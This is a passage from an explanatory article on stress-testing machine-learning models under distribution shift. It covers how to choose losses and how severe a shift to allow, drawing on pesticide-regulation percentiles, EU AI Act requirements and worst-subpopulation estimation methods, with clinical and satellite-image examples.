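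When the metric is utility, the worst test data instead give more weight to low earners and to better-off people whose income the model badly underestimates, because money then goes to people who gain little from it. They give little weight to people whose actual and predicted incomes are both high, even when the prediction is far off, because these people would be unlikely to receive money anyway.

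The experiment uses real census records, but the decisions are simulated, and no agency used the models to hand out help. States are also a rough stand-in for days in an emergency room. The published comparisons are ratios, so we can't tell from them how many people would lose out. The experiment does show that the choice of loss can greatly change the worst mix, even when the model, the data and the allowed amount of shift stay the same.

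### Later work and other evidence

Later research has mostly built on decision loss. *Robust Decision-Focused Learning via Worst-Case Regret Minimization* trains models against the worst regret under measurement errors and distribution shift. *Gen-DFL* trains them on samples from the unfavourable tail of a learned distribution. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) tests, after deployment, whether a shift has made an existing decision bad enough to be worth recomputing. No one seems to have directly replicated or rebutted the census result.

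Other fields provide independent evidence that the worst group depends on the metric, even when no resource is scarce. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, trained a model to predict deaths in hospital from the records of 212,140 patients. Its average loss was generally higher in groups where death was more common. In the data, 0.7% of patients aged 18 to 30 died, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 90, so the average loss makes the young look like an easy group.

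That is largely due to the death rates. A model that simply predicted each group's death rate for every patient in the group would have a cross-entropy of about 0.04 for the youngest patients and 0.17 for the oldest. Pfohl and colleagues also measured how well the model ranks patients, using the chance that it gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. This was 0.73 for both the youngest and the oldest, the lowest of any age group, compared with 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 45. The estimate for the youngest is uncertain (0.64 to 0.80) because so few of them died. Still, an evaluator who looked only at average loss would have had no reason to examine the youngest patients.

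When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested many face recognition algorithms in 2019, the group with the worst results similarly depended on the kind of error, and also on image quality. With mugshots, false matches between different people were common for American Indian, African American and Asian faces, according to Courthouse News. But African American faces, along with white faces, had the lowest rate of missed matches, in which an algorithm fails to recognise the same person in two photographs, according to a summary published by Explore AI Ethics (2019). With lower-quality photographs from border crossings, missed matches were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

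### Choosing the loss

An evaluator should start by writing down the decision that follows from the system's output. For example, "The ten patients with the highest scores get a bed in intensive care tonight" shows that the order of patients near tenth place matters and the exact probabilities do not. "The model predicts the risk of death" is too vague to show this. If a doctor instead uses the probability to decide whether to operate, the evaluator needs to know whether about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% die.

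The next step is to list the people each kind of error harms. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, an ongoing set of face recognition test results, describes the relative importance of differences in false and missed matches as "highly application dependent". A user may have to try a door lock again after a missed match, while a false match in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

In British policing, the people who choose the facial recognition system are not the ones who bear its false matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Cognitec NPL Equitability Report* (2025) evaluated the software used to search the UK's Police National Database. At a lower setting, searches produced false positives for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects (9.9% for Black women), according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces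 lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. A loss based on the number of leads would have favoured the version the police wanted. The Home Office says it has since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

Once evaluators know who bears the errors, they can set weights. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that common scores such as accuracy do not properly reflect that some clinical errors are worse than others. It proposes choosing the score based on how bad each kind of error is and on the uncertainty about how common the disease will be. The weights often do not have to be exact. In the two-group example, any weight above 13.5 leads to the same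 worst mix, so doctors who disagree about whether a missed case is 20 or 50 times as bad as a false alarm can still agree on the test.

Finally, the evaluator should check whether errors interact, meaning that a change in one person's score could alter what happens to someone else. This can happen when there is a fixed budget, a queue or a quota, and the loss then has to score whole groups. Otherwise, a loss that scores each person separately is enough, and the search for worst-case data is much easier.

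### One score or several

If a system can do several kinds of harm, the evaluator can combine them into one weighted score or search for a separate worst case for each. In the two-group example, a combined score that gives missed cases a weight of 20 makes A the worst case, at 81 per hundred people. Reporting only that result would hide the false alarms that affect 28% of people in B. Separate searches would identify B as the worst case for false alarms and A as the worst case for missed cases, which affect 4% of its people.

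Adding up the separate worst cases would give 20 × 4 + 28 = 108, which is higher than any real mix could produce, because a population cannot be all A and all B at once. A combined search avoids this overestimate. It suits a single decision about whether to use the system, provided that the people affected accept the weights.

Even a simple metric gives weights to different kinds of error. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes a task of detecting toxic comments about different groups of people. For simplicity, *WILDS* replaced the original competition's complicated mixture of metrics with accuracy in the worst group. The paper acknowledges that this gives false positives and false negatives equal weight.

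Developers who rely on one metric can also make another worse. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets with 20 different methods. On representative datasets, models with higher accuracy in their worst group tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. A model that looks for disease on chest X-rays could therefore miss fewer cases in its worst group but give less trustworthy positive results.

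Separate worst cases are therefore the better default when harms fall on different people or the weights are in dispute. The evaluator can still add a combined score for the final decision. Scoring each worst mix under every other loss, as Ren and colleagues did, is also worthwhile because it takes little extra work once the searches are done and reveals cases where one loss misses most of another harm.

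### Fixing the losses in advance

One objection to using several losses is that a developer can report the one that makes the system look robust, while a critic reports the one that makes it look worst. Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% probability of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) shows how much a measured loss in performance can depend on the metric. One of the methods it tested adjusts a model's decision thresholds to make error rates more equal between groups. The method lowered accuracy in the worst group by 13.3 percentage points but balanced accuracy in the worst group by only 3.2 points, and a company selling it could truthfully quote either number. Balanced accuracy averages the share of positive cases and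 the share of negative cases that the model gets right.

The worst group also depends on how the metric treats small groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) compares raw accuracy, accuracy plus a margin for uncertainty, and accuracy minus that margin. For a group of $n$ people with accuracy $m$, the margin is $1.64\sqrt{m(1-m)/n}$. Suppose a model is right for 80% of a group of 20 people and 82% of a group of 2,000. The small group has the lower raw accuracy, but adding the margin raises it to 95%, against 83% for the large group, so the large group becomes the worst. In some real datasets, each of the three metrics gave a different worst group.

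It is best to fix the losses, their weights and the treatment of small groups before searching for the worst test data, and to name one loss as primary. *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (2026) did something similar in a study of how to divide computing effort among problems for neural networks to solve. Before a confirmatory run, the researchers registered a primary measure and required the lower end of the confidence interval for the gain to be at least 2%. They then changed only the random seeds and ran only the registered tests. The gain was 11.5%, with an interval from 7.4% to 19.7%.

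Fixing the losses early keeps evaluators from choosing whichever ones suit them, but it can also commit them to the wrong ones. If they discover a harm that nobody had listed, they should still measure it and report that they added it after seeing the results.

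## Deciding which conditions count as possible and how severe to go

After choosing the loss, the evaluator has to define the allowed set of conditions. If the set is too small, the test leaves out conditions that the system will meet, but if it is too large, the worst case may be one that could never happen, and even a good system will fail. Pesticide regulators face the same problem with soils and weather, and they have published their answers and reasons.

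### The realistic worst case

FOCUS, a European forum of regulators, companies and research institutes, develops standard methods for predicting where pesticides end up. In 2000 it published nine scenarios for estimating how much of a pesticide seeps into groundwater. FOCUS aimed for conditions at about the 90th percentile of vulnerability, meaning that roughly one situation in ten is worse. Regulators often call this level a realistic worst case.

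Finding that level directly would have required running a few hundred scenarios for every substance and ranking the results, and FOCUS lacked the data. It split the severity evenly between soil and weather and set each at its 80th percentile. The combined percentile depends on how the two interact, and FOCUS's reasoning gives a range from 64% (0.8 × 0.8, the share of situations in which neither soil nor weather is worse than the chosen one) to 96% (every situation except those in which both are worse). If soil and weather are independent and equally variable, and their effects multiply, the combination is near the 88th percentile, close to the goal.

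Experts chose the soils mostly by judgement, so the selection is less precise than these numbers imply. The Hamburg soil came from a German survey meant to find a worst case, so it is well beyond the 80th percentile.

Regulators also need a rule for combining results from several scenarios. FOCUS (2002) describes the EU's rule at the time, which set a limit of 0.1 micrograms per litre. A substance that stayed below the limit in every relevant scenario was probably safe in the great majority of situations. But the EU could still, in principle, approve a substance that passed in only one scenario, possibly with restrictions, and each country would then check its own conditions. An evaluator with results from nine hospitals could similarly require an AI system to pass in all nine, or approve it only for hospitals like the ones where it passed.

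### Why EFSA aims for the 90th percentile but calculates the 95th

For soil, EFSA wants to know the 90th percentile of a pesticide's concentration across all the fields in a zone where farmers are meant to use it. For a maize pesticide, those are the maize fields. The choice of fields matters as much as the percentile, because different crops grow on different soils.

In the calculation, however, EFSA uses the 95th percentile of fields. After discussions with stakeholders, it let applicants enter median or average values for a substance's properties, such as how fast it breaks down. The true values are uncertain, and including that uncertainty would spread the possible concentrations more widely and raise their 90th percentile. EFSA used a higher percentile of fields to compensate for leaving that uncertainty out.

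A rough calculation shows how much uncertainty this covers. Suppose the logarithms of the concentrations follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 across fields. The 95th percentile across fields is then 1.645 above the median. If uncertainty about the substance adds an independent spread of $u$, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+u^2}$, and the 90th percentile of the combined distribution is $1.28\sqrt{1+u^2}$ above the median. The two percentiles are equal when $u$ is about 0.8, so under these assumptions the 95th percentile is enough as long as uncertainty about the substance is at most four fifths as large as the variation between fields.

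AI evaluators often make a similar simplification when they treat each group's measured error rate as exact. They could compensate by using a more severe mix of groups, but they would have to check, as here, that the mix is severe enough.

### Tiers

EFSA's assessment starts with a simple, cautious calculation, which the applicant can replace with more detailed ones. All of these tiers aim at the same 90th percentile. EFSA multiplies the results of the simple tiers by adjustment factors to make those tiers stricter than the detailed ones.

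| Tier | Method | Factor for total soil | Factor for pore water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple model, one predefined soil per zone | 1.4 × 3.0 = 4.2 | 1.6 × 4.0 = 6.4 |
| 2 | Simple model, all fields of the actual crop | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 3A | Detailed model, at the location found in tier 2 | none | none |
| 4 | Measurements after approval | none | none |

The factors of 1.4 and 1.6 allow for the chance that the 95th-percentile field for one crop is worse than the 95th-percentile field for all crops together. The factors of 3 and 4 allow for the chance that the simple model underestimates the concentration. A tier 1 calculation of 0.5 mg/kg in total soil therefore becomes 2.1 mg/kg (0.5 × 1.4 × 3).

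Tier 1 also assumes that all the spray reaches the soil. From tier 2 onwards, the applicant can subtract any spray that stays on the crop after rain. If flowering maize catches 75% of the spray and rain washes off 70% of that, the share that reaches the soil is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.70, or about 78%.

Applicants may skip the lower tiers. Those who pass at tier 1 save work, and those who fail can show that the failure came from the cautious method. Letting applicants stop at a simple tier is fair only if a substance that passes there would also pass a detailed one. EFSA warns that its factors may not guarantee this for pesticides that farmers apply several times between December and February, and sends those applicants straight to tier 3A.

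An AI evaluator can get the same consistency without adjustment factors by making each allowed set a subset of the one before. The worst case in a set is always at least as bad as the worst case in any of its subsets, so a system that passes on the larger set will also pass on the smaller one, provided the search found the worst case in the larger set. Take the earlier system, which errs on 5% of group A and 30% of group B, and suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 15%. If every mix of the two groups is possible, the worst-case risk is 30% and the system fails. If records show that B never exceeds 30% of cases, the worst-case risk falls to 12.5% and the system passes. If the limit were 35%, the system would pass with every mix allowed, and the evaluator wouldn't need the records.

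### How the EPA chose a percentile for food

When the US EPA assessed how much of a pesticide someone might eat in one day, it had to decide how extreme a case to consider across people rather than fields. *Choosing a Percentile of Acute Dietary Exposure as a Threshold* (EPA, 2000) describes two methods that use different percentiles.

The older method assumes that farmers use the pesticide on all of every crop for which it is approved, and that all of this food contains the maximum legal residue. EPA then takes the 95th percentile of exposure. The newer method simulates exposure by combining people's recorded diets with residues drawn at random from measurements, and can account for the share of each crop that farmers actually treat. After many draws, EPA takes the 99.9th percentile of exposure and compares it with a dose it considers safe for one day.

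For one widely used pesticide, the 99.9th percentile gave far lower results, even though it sounds much stricter. The table shows exposure as a percentage of the reference dose, an amount a person can safely take in on one day.

| Group | 95th percentile, cautious inputs | 99.9th percentile, realistic inputs |
|---|---|---|
| US population | 770% | 50% |
| Infants | 1,500% | 38% |
| Children aged 1 to 6 | 1,610% | 67% |

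The older method's estimates are 15 to 40 times as high. You can therefore learn little about a test's severity from a percentile unless you also know what went into the calculation.

Some critics thought the new policy protected too few people. The United States had about 270 million people, so if exposure at the 99.9th percentile just equalled the safe dose, 270,000 people could exceed it every day. EPA answered that most would exceed it only slightly, and that it sets the safe dose well below the highest dose that produced no harm in animals, usually by a factor of 100 to 1,000. It also calculated that a typical person would exceed the safe dose once every two or three years. At the 99th percentile, this would happen once every few months.

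Others, including the US Department of Agriculture, objected that the data were too thin for such an extreme percentile. The food survey covered only 202 infants and 606 days, so the top 0.1% was less than one day's record. EPA replied that an ordinary meal with an unusually high residue can also produce a high exposure. It also found that about 1,000 rounds of the simulation gave stable estimates, generally varying by less than 1% to 3%. This second argument is weaker, because stable estimates show only that the computer made enough random draws, not that the 202 infants represent all the others. EPA was about to switch to a survey with 1,486 infants, and its policy calls for a check on whether a few unusual records are driving the result.

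The percentile is a default that EPA can depart from in a particular case. EPA still lists the policy on a web page last updated in August 2025.

### When cautious assumptions multiply

The gap between EPA's two methods illustrates a long-standing complaint about worst-case assessment. In *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (1991), Belzer, then an economist at the White House's Office of Management and Budget, argued that American agencies made cautious assumptions at each step and multiplied them together.

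In Belzer's drinking-water example, assessors assumed that an adult drinks two litres of tap water a day, all from one contaminated source, for 70 years. According to Belzer, the average adult drank 1.4 litres of all beverages a day, less than half of it water, spent more than half of their waking hours away from home, and stayed in one residence for nine years. He calculated that the three assumptions together overstated average exposure more than fifty-fold. In another case, EPA's estimates for the chemicals in wood-preserving waste added up to a lifetime cancer risk of 42, which would mean that each exposed person developed a fatal cancer about every two years.

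Suppose that exposure is the product of three independent factors, and that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An assessor sets each factor at its 95th percentile, which is 1.645 above its median on the logarithmic scale. Logarithms add when factors are multiplied, so the result is 3 × 1.645, or 4.93, above the median of the product. But the factors are rarely all high at once, so the standard deviation of the product's logarithm is only $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. This puts the result 4.93 / 1.73, or 2.85, standard deviations above the median, at the 99.8th percentile. About one situation in 450 would exceed it, rather than the one in 20 that the assessor intended. With five factors, about one in 8,500 would.

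The effect on the estimate can also be large. If each factor's 95th percentile is three times its median, the assessor's figure is 27 times the median exposure, while the true 95th percentile of exposure is only 6.7 times the median. The assessor would get the true figure by setting each factor at about its 83rd percentile.

Compounding is weaker when one factor varies much more than the others, or when the factors rise and fall together. For example, someone may drink a lot of tap water because they are at home all day. If three factors rose and fell in perfect step, setting each at its 95th percentile would give exactly the 95th percentile of their product.

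There is also a good case for caution in a first screening. EPA says it relies on its most cautious estimates only when they show an acceptable risk, and otherwise collects better data. An overestimate then leads to further analysis instead of a needless ban. Another common defence is that assessors exaggerate exposure through the routes they can measure to make up for the routes they can't. Belzer accepted that this argument once had some force, but objected that agencies had since added the missing routes and made cautious assumptions about those too. He also pointed out that agencies are more cautious about some dangers than others, so their estimates can lead governments to spend money on the smaller danger.

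Belzer's remedy was to calculate the whole distribution of risk from realistic inputs and let officials add an openly stated safety margin at the end. EPA's simulation does this only for exposure, applying the percentile to the final amount a person eats. For toxicity, EPA's method still relies on fixed uncertainty factors, although a scientific panel that advised the agency recommended modelling how people's sensitivity varies too.

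For AI, the same remedy means using combinations of conditions that occur in real data. An evaluator with data from many hospitals should measure the loss at each hospital and take a high percentile of those losses, rather than combine the oldest patients from one hospital, the worst scanner from another and the highest disease rate from a third. If there are too few hospitals for that, the evaluator has to describe the allowed set of conditions in some other way.

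### A list of named conditions

The simplest allowed set is a list of conditions, such as "portable X-ray machine", "patient over 80" and "image taken at night". Anyone can read the list and dispute what it includes. It leaves out any condition that nobody thought to add, so it offers little protection against surprises.

Testing every combination of the items on a list can also produce impossible cases. Three conditions with ten levels each give 1,000 combinations, and some may be as unrealistic as the mixture of night air and daytime heat in the American accident rule.

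To decide how long the list of conditions should be, the evaluator can write it from the records of all hospitals but one, then count the cases at the remaining hospital that match nothing on it. The evaluator repeats this, leaving out each hospital in turn. If 8% of cases typically match nothing on the list, then about 8% of cases at a new hospital probably won't either. The records also show which combinations of conditions have occurred.

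### A smallest subpopulation

The evaluator can instead allow any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data, as Li and colleagues do. No kind of case can then become more than 1/α times as common as it is in the data. This rules out conditions that are missing from the data, and it rules out a small group growing by more than that factor.

Searching for the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of cases can produce a group with nothing in common except the system's mistakes. If a medical system errs on 20% of cases, α is 20% and the features are detailed enough to single out every error, the worst subpopulation consists entirely of errors, and no hospital will ever admit exactly those patients. The evaluator can prevent this by defining subpopulations with a few features that could plausibly shift together, such as age and type of clinic.

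Past growth in groups' shares of the data sets an upper limit on α. If the group whose share grew by the largest factor went from 10% of the original data to 30% at another site, the ratio is 3 and α should be no more than one third. Ratios for tiny groups are unreliable, though. If a group has two patients among 1,000 at one hospital and eight among 1,000 at another, its share has quadrupled, possibly by chance.

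### A statistical distance

A third type of limit measures how much the new mix differs from the original and allows any mix within a chosen distance. The two main families of distance measures allow quite different changes.

An f-divergence compares how common each type of case is in the two mixes. If type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the original data and $q_i$ of the new data, then

$$D_f = \sum_i p_i \, f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right)$$

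Here $f$ is a curve that bends upwards and equals zero when the ratio is 1. The divergence is zero if the two mixes are identical and grows as they become more different. The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses $f(r) = r \ln r$, and the chi-square divergence uses $f(r) = (r-1)^2$.

Suppose the evaluator sets the limit just high enough for a group to grow from 10% to 30% of cases. That limit is a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.154 or a chi-square divergence of 0.444. The table shows how large rarer groups could become under these two limits and under a minimum subpopulation size of one third.

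| Original share | Smallest subpopulation of one third | Chi-square limit | Kullback–Leibler limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1% | 3% | 7.6% | 10.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 5.1% |

All three limits give the same result for the group the evaluator had in mind. But the Kullback–Leibler limit also lets a group that makes up 1 in 1,000 cases become about fifty times as common. That increase might be realistic for an infectious disease but would probably never happen for a stable genetic condition.

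Both of these f-divergences are infinite for any mix that includes a type of case missing from the original data, so they rule out such mixes. They also ignore how similar the types are. If each age is a separate type, replacing 60-year-olds with 61-year-olds counts as much as replacing them with babies.

The Wasserstein distance takes similarity into account. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* defines it as the least change needed to transform one population into the other. In the simplest version, each person in the old population is matched with someone in the new one so that the total difference is as small as possible, and the distance is the average difference. If 10% of patients become ten years older, the distance is one year.

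This distance allows cases that the original data lack, such as patients slightly older than any so far. But in the simple version, making 1% of patients a hundred years older gives a distance of one year, the same as making 10% of patients ten years older. The 2026 paper squares the differences, so the values become 100 and 10. The evaluator must also decide how features compare, for example how many years of age equal one point of blood pressure.

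The paper moves the average of one named feature, such as age, in steps between that feature's 5th and 95th percentiles. At each step, it finds the closest population with the new average, which in this setting is the one where everyone's value changes by the same amount. If the average age is 40 and the 95th percentile is 65, the top step makes everyone 25 years older, so a person of 90 becomes 115, while everyone's education and working hours stay the same. The paper describes such populations as plausible, but an evaluator would need to remove impossible cases like this one. Since nobody knows the right answers for invented people, the paper measures how the model's predictions change, not how often they are wrong.

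To decide how large a statistical distance to allow, an evaluator can measure the distance between the original data and the data from each of the other sites or years. Part of each measured distance will be noise, because even two random halves of one hospital's patients differ slightly. The distance between such halves shows how much to discount. If the records are detailed, the evaluator also has to group similar patients before calculating an f-divergence, because hardly any two patients are identical and the result would otherwise be infinite.

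### Limits on named causes

The evaluator can also name what might change, limit how much it can change, and hold everything else fixed, as Subbaswamy and colleagues did with test ordering in the sepsis study. The evaluation then excludes every shift with another cause, such as a new disease or an ageing population.

An evaluation based on a named cause can still include impossible conditions if that cause normally brings other changes with it. A hospital that doubles its testing may do so because sicker patients are arriving, or may start to test people with milder symptoms. Keeping the patients the same in the evaluation then creates a hospital that could not exist. The evaluator should ask someone who knows the setting which things change together, and vary them together in the evaluation.

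Differences between real sites can be used to limit how severe a shift to test. The two hospitals in the sepsis study tested 11% and 23% of emergency patients. The odds of being tested were therefore 11 to 89 at the first and 23 to 77 at the second, or about 2.4 times higher. If the evaluator uses that factor as the limit for every patient, someone with a 50% chance of a test at the first hospital could have a chance of up to 71%. This limit is approximate, because the second hospital may order far more tests for some patients and no more for others.

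Limits on named causes are usually the best choice when people understand how the setting can change. A limit on statistical distance is more useful for changes that nobody has thought of, but it allows the data to shift in any direction, while real populations tend to shift in only a few directions. An evaluator can use both, with a generous limit on the named causes and a small statistical distance for everything else.

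### How many past shifts are enough

All these methods rely on past changes, which are often few. Suppose an evaluator has measured the shift from the original data to each of $n$ other hospitals and sets the limit at the largest. If the next hospital comes from the same population as the others, the probability that its shift exceeds the limit is $1/(n+1)$. With nine hospitals, that probability is one in ten, which puts the limit at about the level of a realistic worst case. The evaluator would need 19 hospitals to reduce it to one in 20, and 99 hospitals to reduce it to one in 100.

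Comparing every pair of hospitals does not solve this problem. Ten hospitals give 45 pairs, but one unusual hospital affects nine of them. Consecutive years are also a poor substitute for separate sites, since one year tends to resemble the next until something changes abruptly. An evaluator with data from four hospitals can't honestly claim to have tested at the 95th percentile. A more informative report gives the loss at several sizes of the allowed set and marks the largest shift seen so far.

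### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main technical requirements to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of a system in its intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set beforehand.

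Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Article 10 requires the provider's data to take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which the system is intended to be used. The instructions for users must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or robustness.

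Together, these articles outline an allowed set that covers the intended setting, predictable misuse, faults and changes in the surroundings. They do not set how severe those conditions should be. The Act has no equivalent of the 90th percentile of treated fields, so it does not specify how unlikely a condition has to be before the provider can ignore it.

European standards are supposed to supply more of this detail, and a provider that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been slow to finish them. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025, partly because the standards were late, the European Commission proposed moving the start to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

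Road vehicles mostly fall under separate approval rules. The European Commission requires makers of fully automated vehicles to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable safety risk "in the relevant scenarios". More recently, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the framework as setting common safety requirements and a shared method of validation.

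Regulation 185 depends less on fixed tests with pass marks than on a safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that the vehicle is safe. It also relies on the company's safety management and on monitoring after vehicles reach the road, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel UN regulation that calls for simulation, track tests and road tests.

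Under this approach, the manufacturer defines much of the allowed set itself by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to drive, such as motorways in dry weather. Assessors then run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's evidence. Under a proposed explanation of the draft regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the choice of scenarios depends on the driving feature, the declared domain and the scenarios in the safety case. Assessors can test inside the domain, at its boundary or outside it.

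Assessors can also vary the manufacturer's scenarios, for example by changing the starting conditions or the weather, to see whether the original evidence was representative. According to another text on GlobalAutoRegs, the variations should be reasonable and within the abilities of the simulation tools. These variations can reveal that a manufacturer has tested only the easy part of its domain, but conditions that the tools can't simulate will need track or road tests.

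China's representative welcomed the UN drafts in January 2026 but said more work was needed. The representative also described a national regulation that builds on the drafts with more detailed provisions.

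## Reweighting existing data to find the worst group or mix

After defining the allowed set, the evaluator has to find the worst case in it. This takes no new data if the labelled test data already contain every kind of case that matters. The evaluator reweights the existing data and looks for the permitted weights that give the highest weighted average loss.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

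Suppose a system serves ten groups of equal size, with error rates of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 20 and 39%. The average error rate is 10%. It rises to 16.6% for the worst half (the five groups with the highest error rates), 29.5% for the worst fifth, and 39% for the worst tenth, which is the last group alone.

Sorting works for ten groups, but features such as age and blood pressure don't divide people into a short list of groups. Li and colleagues therefore use a formula from finance, where it measures the average loss in an investment's worst outcomes:

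$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,\;0)\big]\right\}$$

Here $Z$ is the set of features the evaluator uses to define subpopulations, $\mu(Z)$ is the average loss for cases with those features, and $\eta$ is a trial cut-off. The formula takes the amount by which each group's loss exceeds the cut-off, counts groups below it as zero, and averages this excess over everyone. Dividing by $\alpha$ converts this to an average over the subpopulation alone, and adding $\eta$ turns it back into a loss.

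One cut-off to try for the worst fifth is 20%. Only the last group exceeds it, by 19 points. Averaged over all ten groups, the excess is 1.9 points. Dividing this by 0.2 gives 9.5, and adding 20 gives 29.5%, as before.

Other cut-offs can give answers that are too high. A cut-off of 30% gives 34.5%, because the formula treats the second-worst group as if its error rate were 30% instead of 20%. A cut-off of 5% gives 34%, because the formula adds up the excess from five groups but averages it over only two. Taking the minimum over all cut-offs avoids both mistakes. It also works for sizes that split a group. For example, the worst 15% contains all of the worst group and half of the second-worst, and its error rate is 32.7%.

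The evaluator therefore only has to search for one number. Comparing subpopulations directly would take far longer, since even with ten groups there are 252 ways to choose five.

### Averaging the loss before searching

The formula ranks cases by $\mu(Z)$, the average loss of similar cases, rather than by each case's own loss. Without the averaging, the worst tenth of cases in the example would have an error rate of 100%, the worst fifth 50% and the worst half 20%. Every system with an average error rate of 10% would get these same numbers, whether its errors were concentrated in one group or spread evenly.

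Such a search would also collect mislabelled cases and patients whose outcome nobody could have predicted. When results are averaged over patients of about the same age, one mislabelled 70-year-old has little effect because the average also includes many correctly labelled patients.

However, averaging over too few features hides real weaknesses. If the data don't record the feature that separates the group with 39% errors from the group with 2%, the two look like one group with 20.5%. If the other groups also merge in pairs, the highest remaining error rate with the lowest, the worst fifth appears to have an error rate of 20.5% instead of 29.5%. Reweighting can't correct for this, because it can't give different weights to people who look the same in the data.

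### Estimating the worst subpopulation

With detailed features, hardly any two cases are identical, so the evaluator has to estimate the average loss of similar cases. The procedure that Li and colleagues propose has five steps:

1. Divide the test data into several equal parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, train a second model to predict the system's loss from the chosen features.
3. In the part set aside, pick out the share α of cases with the highest predicted loss, and use the formula to calculate their average predicted loss.
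4. Add the average difference between the actual and predicted losses of those cases.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

If the second model predicts an error rate of 26% for the cases it chooses and the actual rate is 29%, step 4 adds three percentage points. The final estimate is therefore close to the actual average loss of those cases. But if the second model chooses the wrong cases, their average loss will usually be lower than the true worst subpopulation's, and the system will look more robust than it is.

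Li and colleagues prove that the error of their estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, even if the second model's error shrinks more slowly. The proof assumes, among other things, that the test cases are independent draws from one population and that the developers did not train the system on them.

The estimate becomes less precise as the subpopulation gets smaller. With 10,000 test cases, the worst fifth contains 2,000, and the margin of error around an error rate of 30% is about 2 percentage points. The worst 1% contains only 100 cases, and the margin is about 9 points. Subbaswamy and colleagues add that a flexible model of the loss may smooth over a rare group with high losses, which makes the estimated worst-case loss too low.

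Another option is to start from the highest acceptable error rate instead of α. In the ten-group example, a limit of 15% gives a threshold size of 58%. This approach is still limited by the shortage of data. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) proves that the shift needed to cause a large deterioration is harder to estimate than the shift needed to cause a small one.

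### Drug doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues first tried the procedure on models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong one is dangerous. The data covered 4,788 patients. To choose α, they looked at patients aged 50 or over and found that the smallest racial group among them made up 5% of the data.

In the worst 5%, the loss was as much as six times the average for all four kinds of model, from linear regression to more complex methods that combine many decision trees. Linear regression did about as well as the others at every size, so the test gave no reason to prefer a more complicated model.

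The second application tests whether the worst subpopulation in old data can help predict which model will do best on new data. The task was to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use in satellite images. Li and colleagues compared three standard image models with a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. They defined subpopulations by information such as location, region and cloud cover, and searched for the worst ones in 11,483 images from 2013 or earlier. Then they scored the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

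| Model | Accuracy, old images | Loss, old images | Accuracy, new images | Loss, new images | Accuracy, new images of Africa | Loss, new images of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, standard training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, trained for stability | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

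An evaluator who looked only at average loss on the old images would have chosen the DenseNet trained for stability. But CLIP did better on the worst-subpopulation test, by a margin that grew as the subpopulations got smaller, and it did best on the new images by every measure.

The loss is cross-entropy, so a model that gave all 62 categories the same probability would have a loss of 4.13. In Africa, all three standard models had a higher loss than that, so they must often have been confident and wrong. CLIP's accuracy there was also poor, but its mistakes were less confident.

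This evidence is encouraging but limited. With only four models, a random choice had a one in four chance of picking the best, and researchers already knew that CLIP performed well under other shifts. The test also ranked the models without predicting how much each one's performance would drop, which cannot be predicted from old images alone.

### Holding part of the data fixed

To vary test ordering alone in their sepsis study, Subbaswamy and colleagues sort the variables into those whose distribution stays fixed, those that may shift, and the rest. They then write the distribution of the data as a product:

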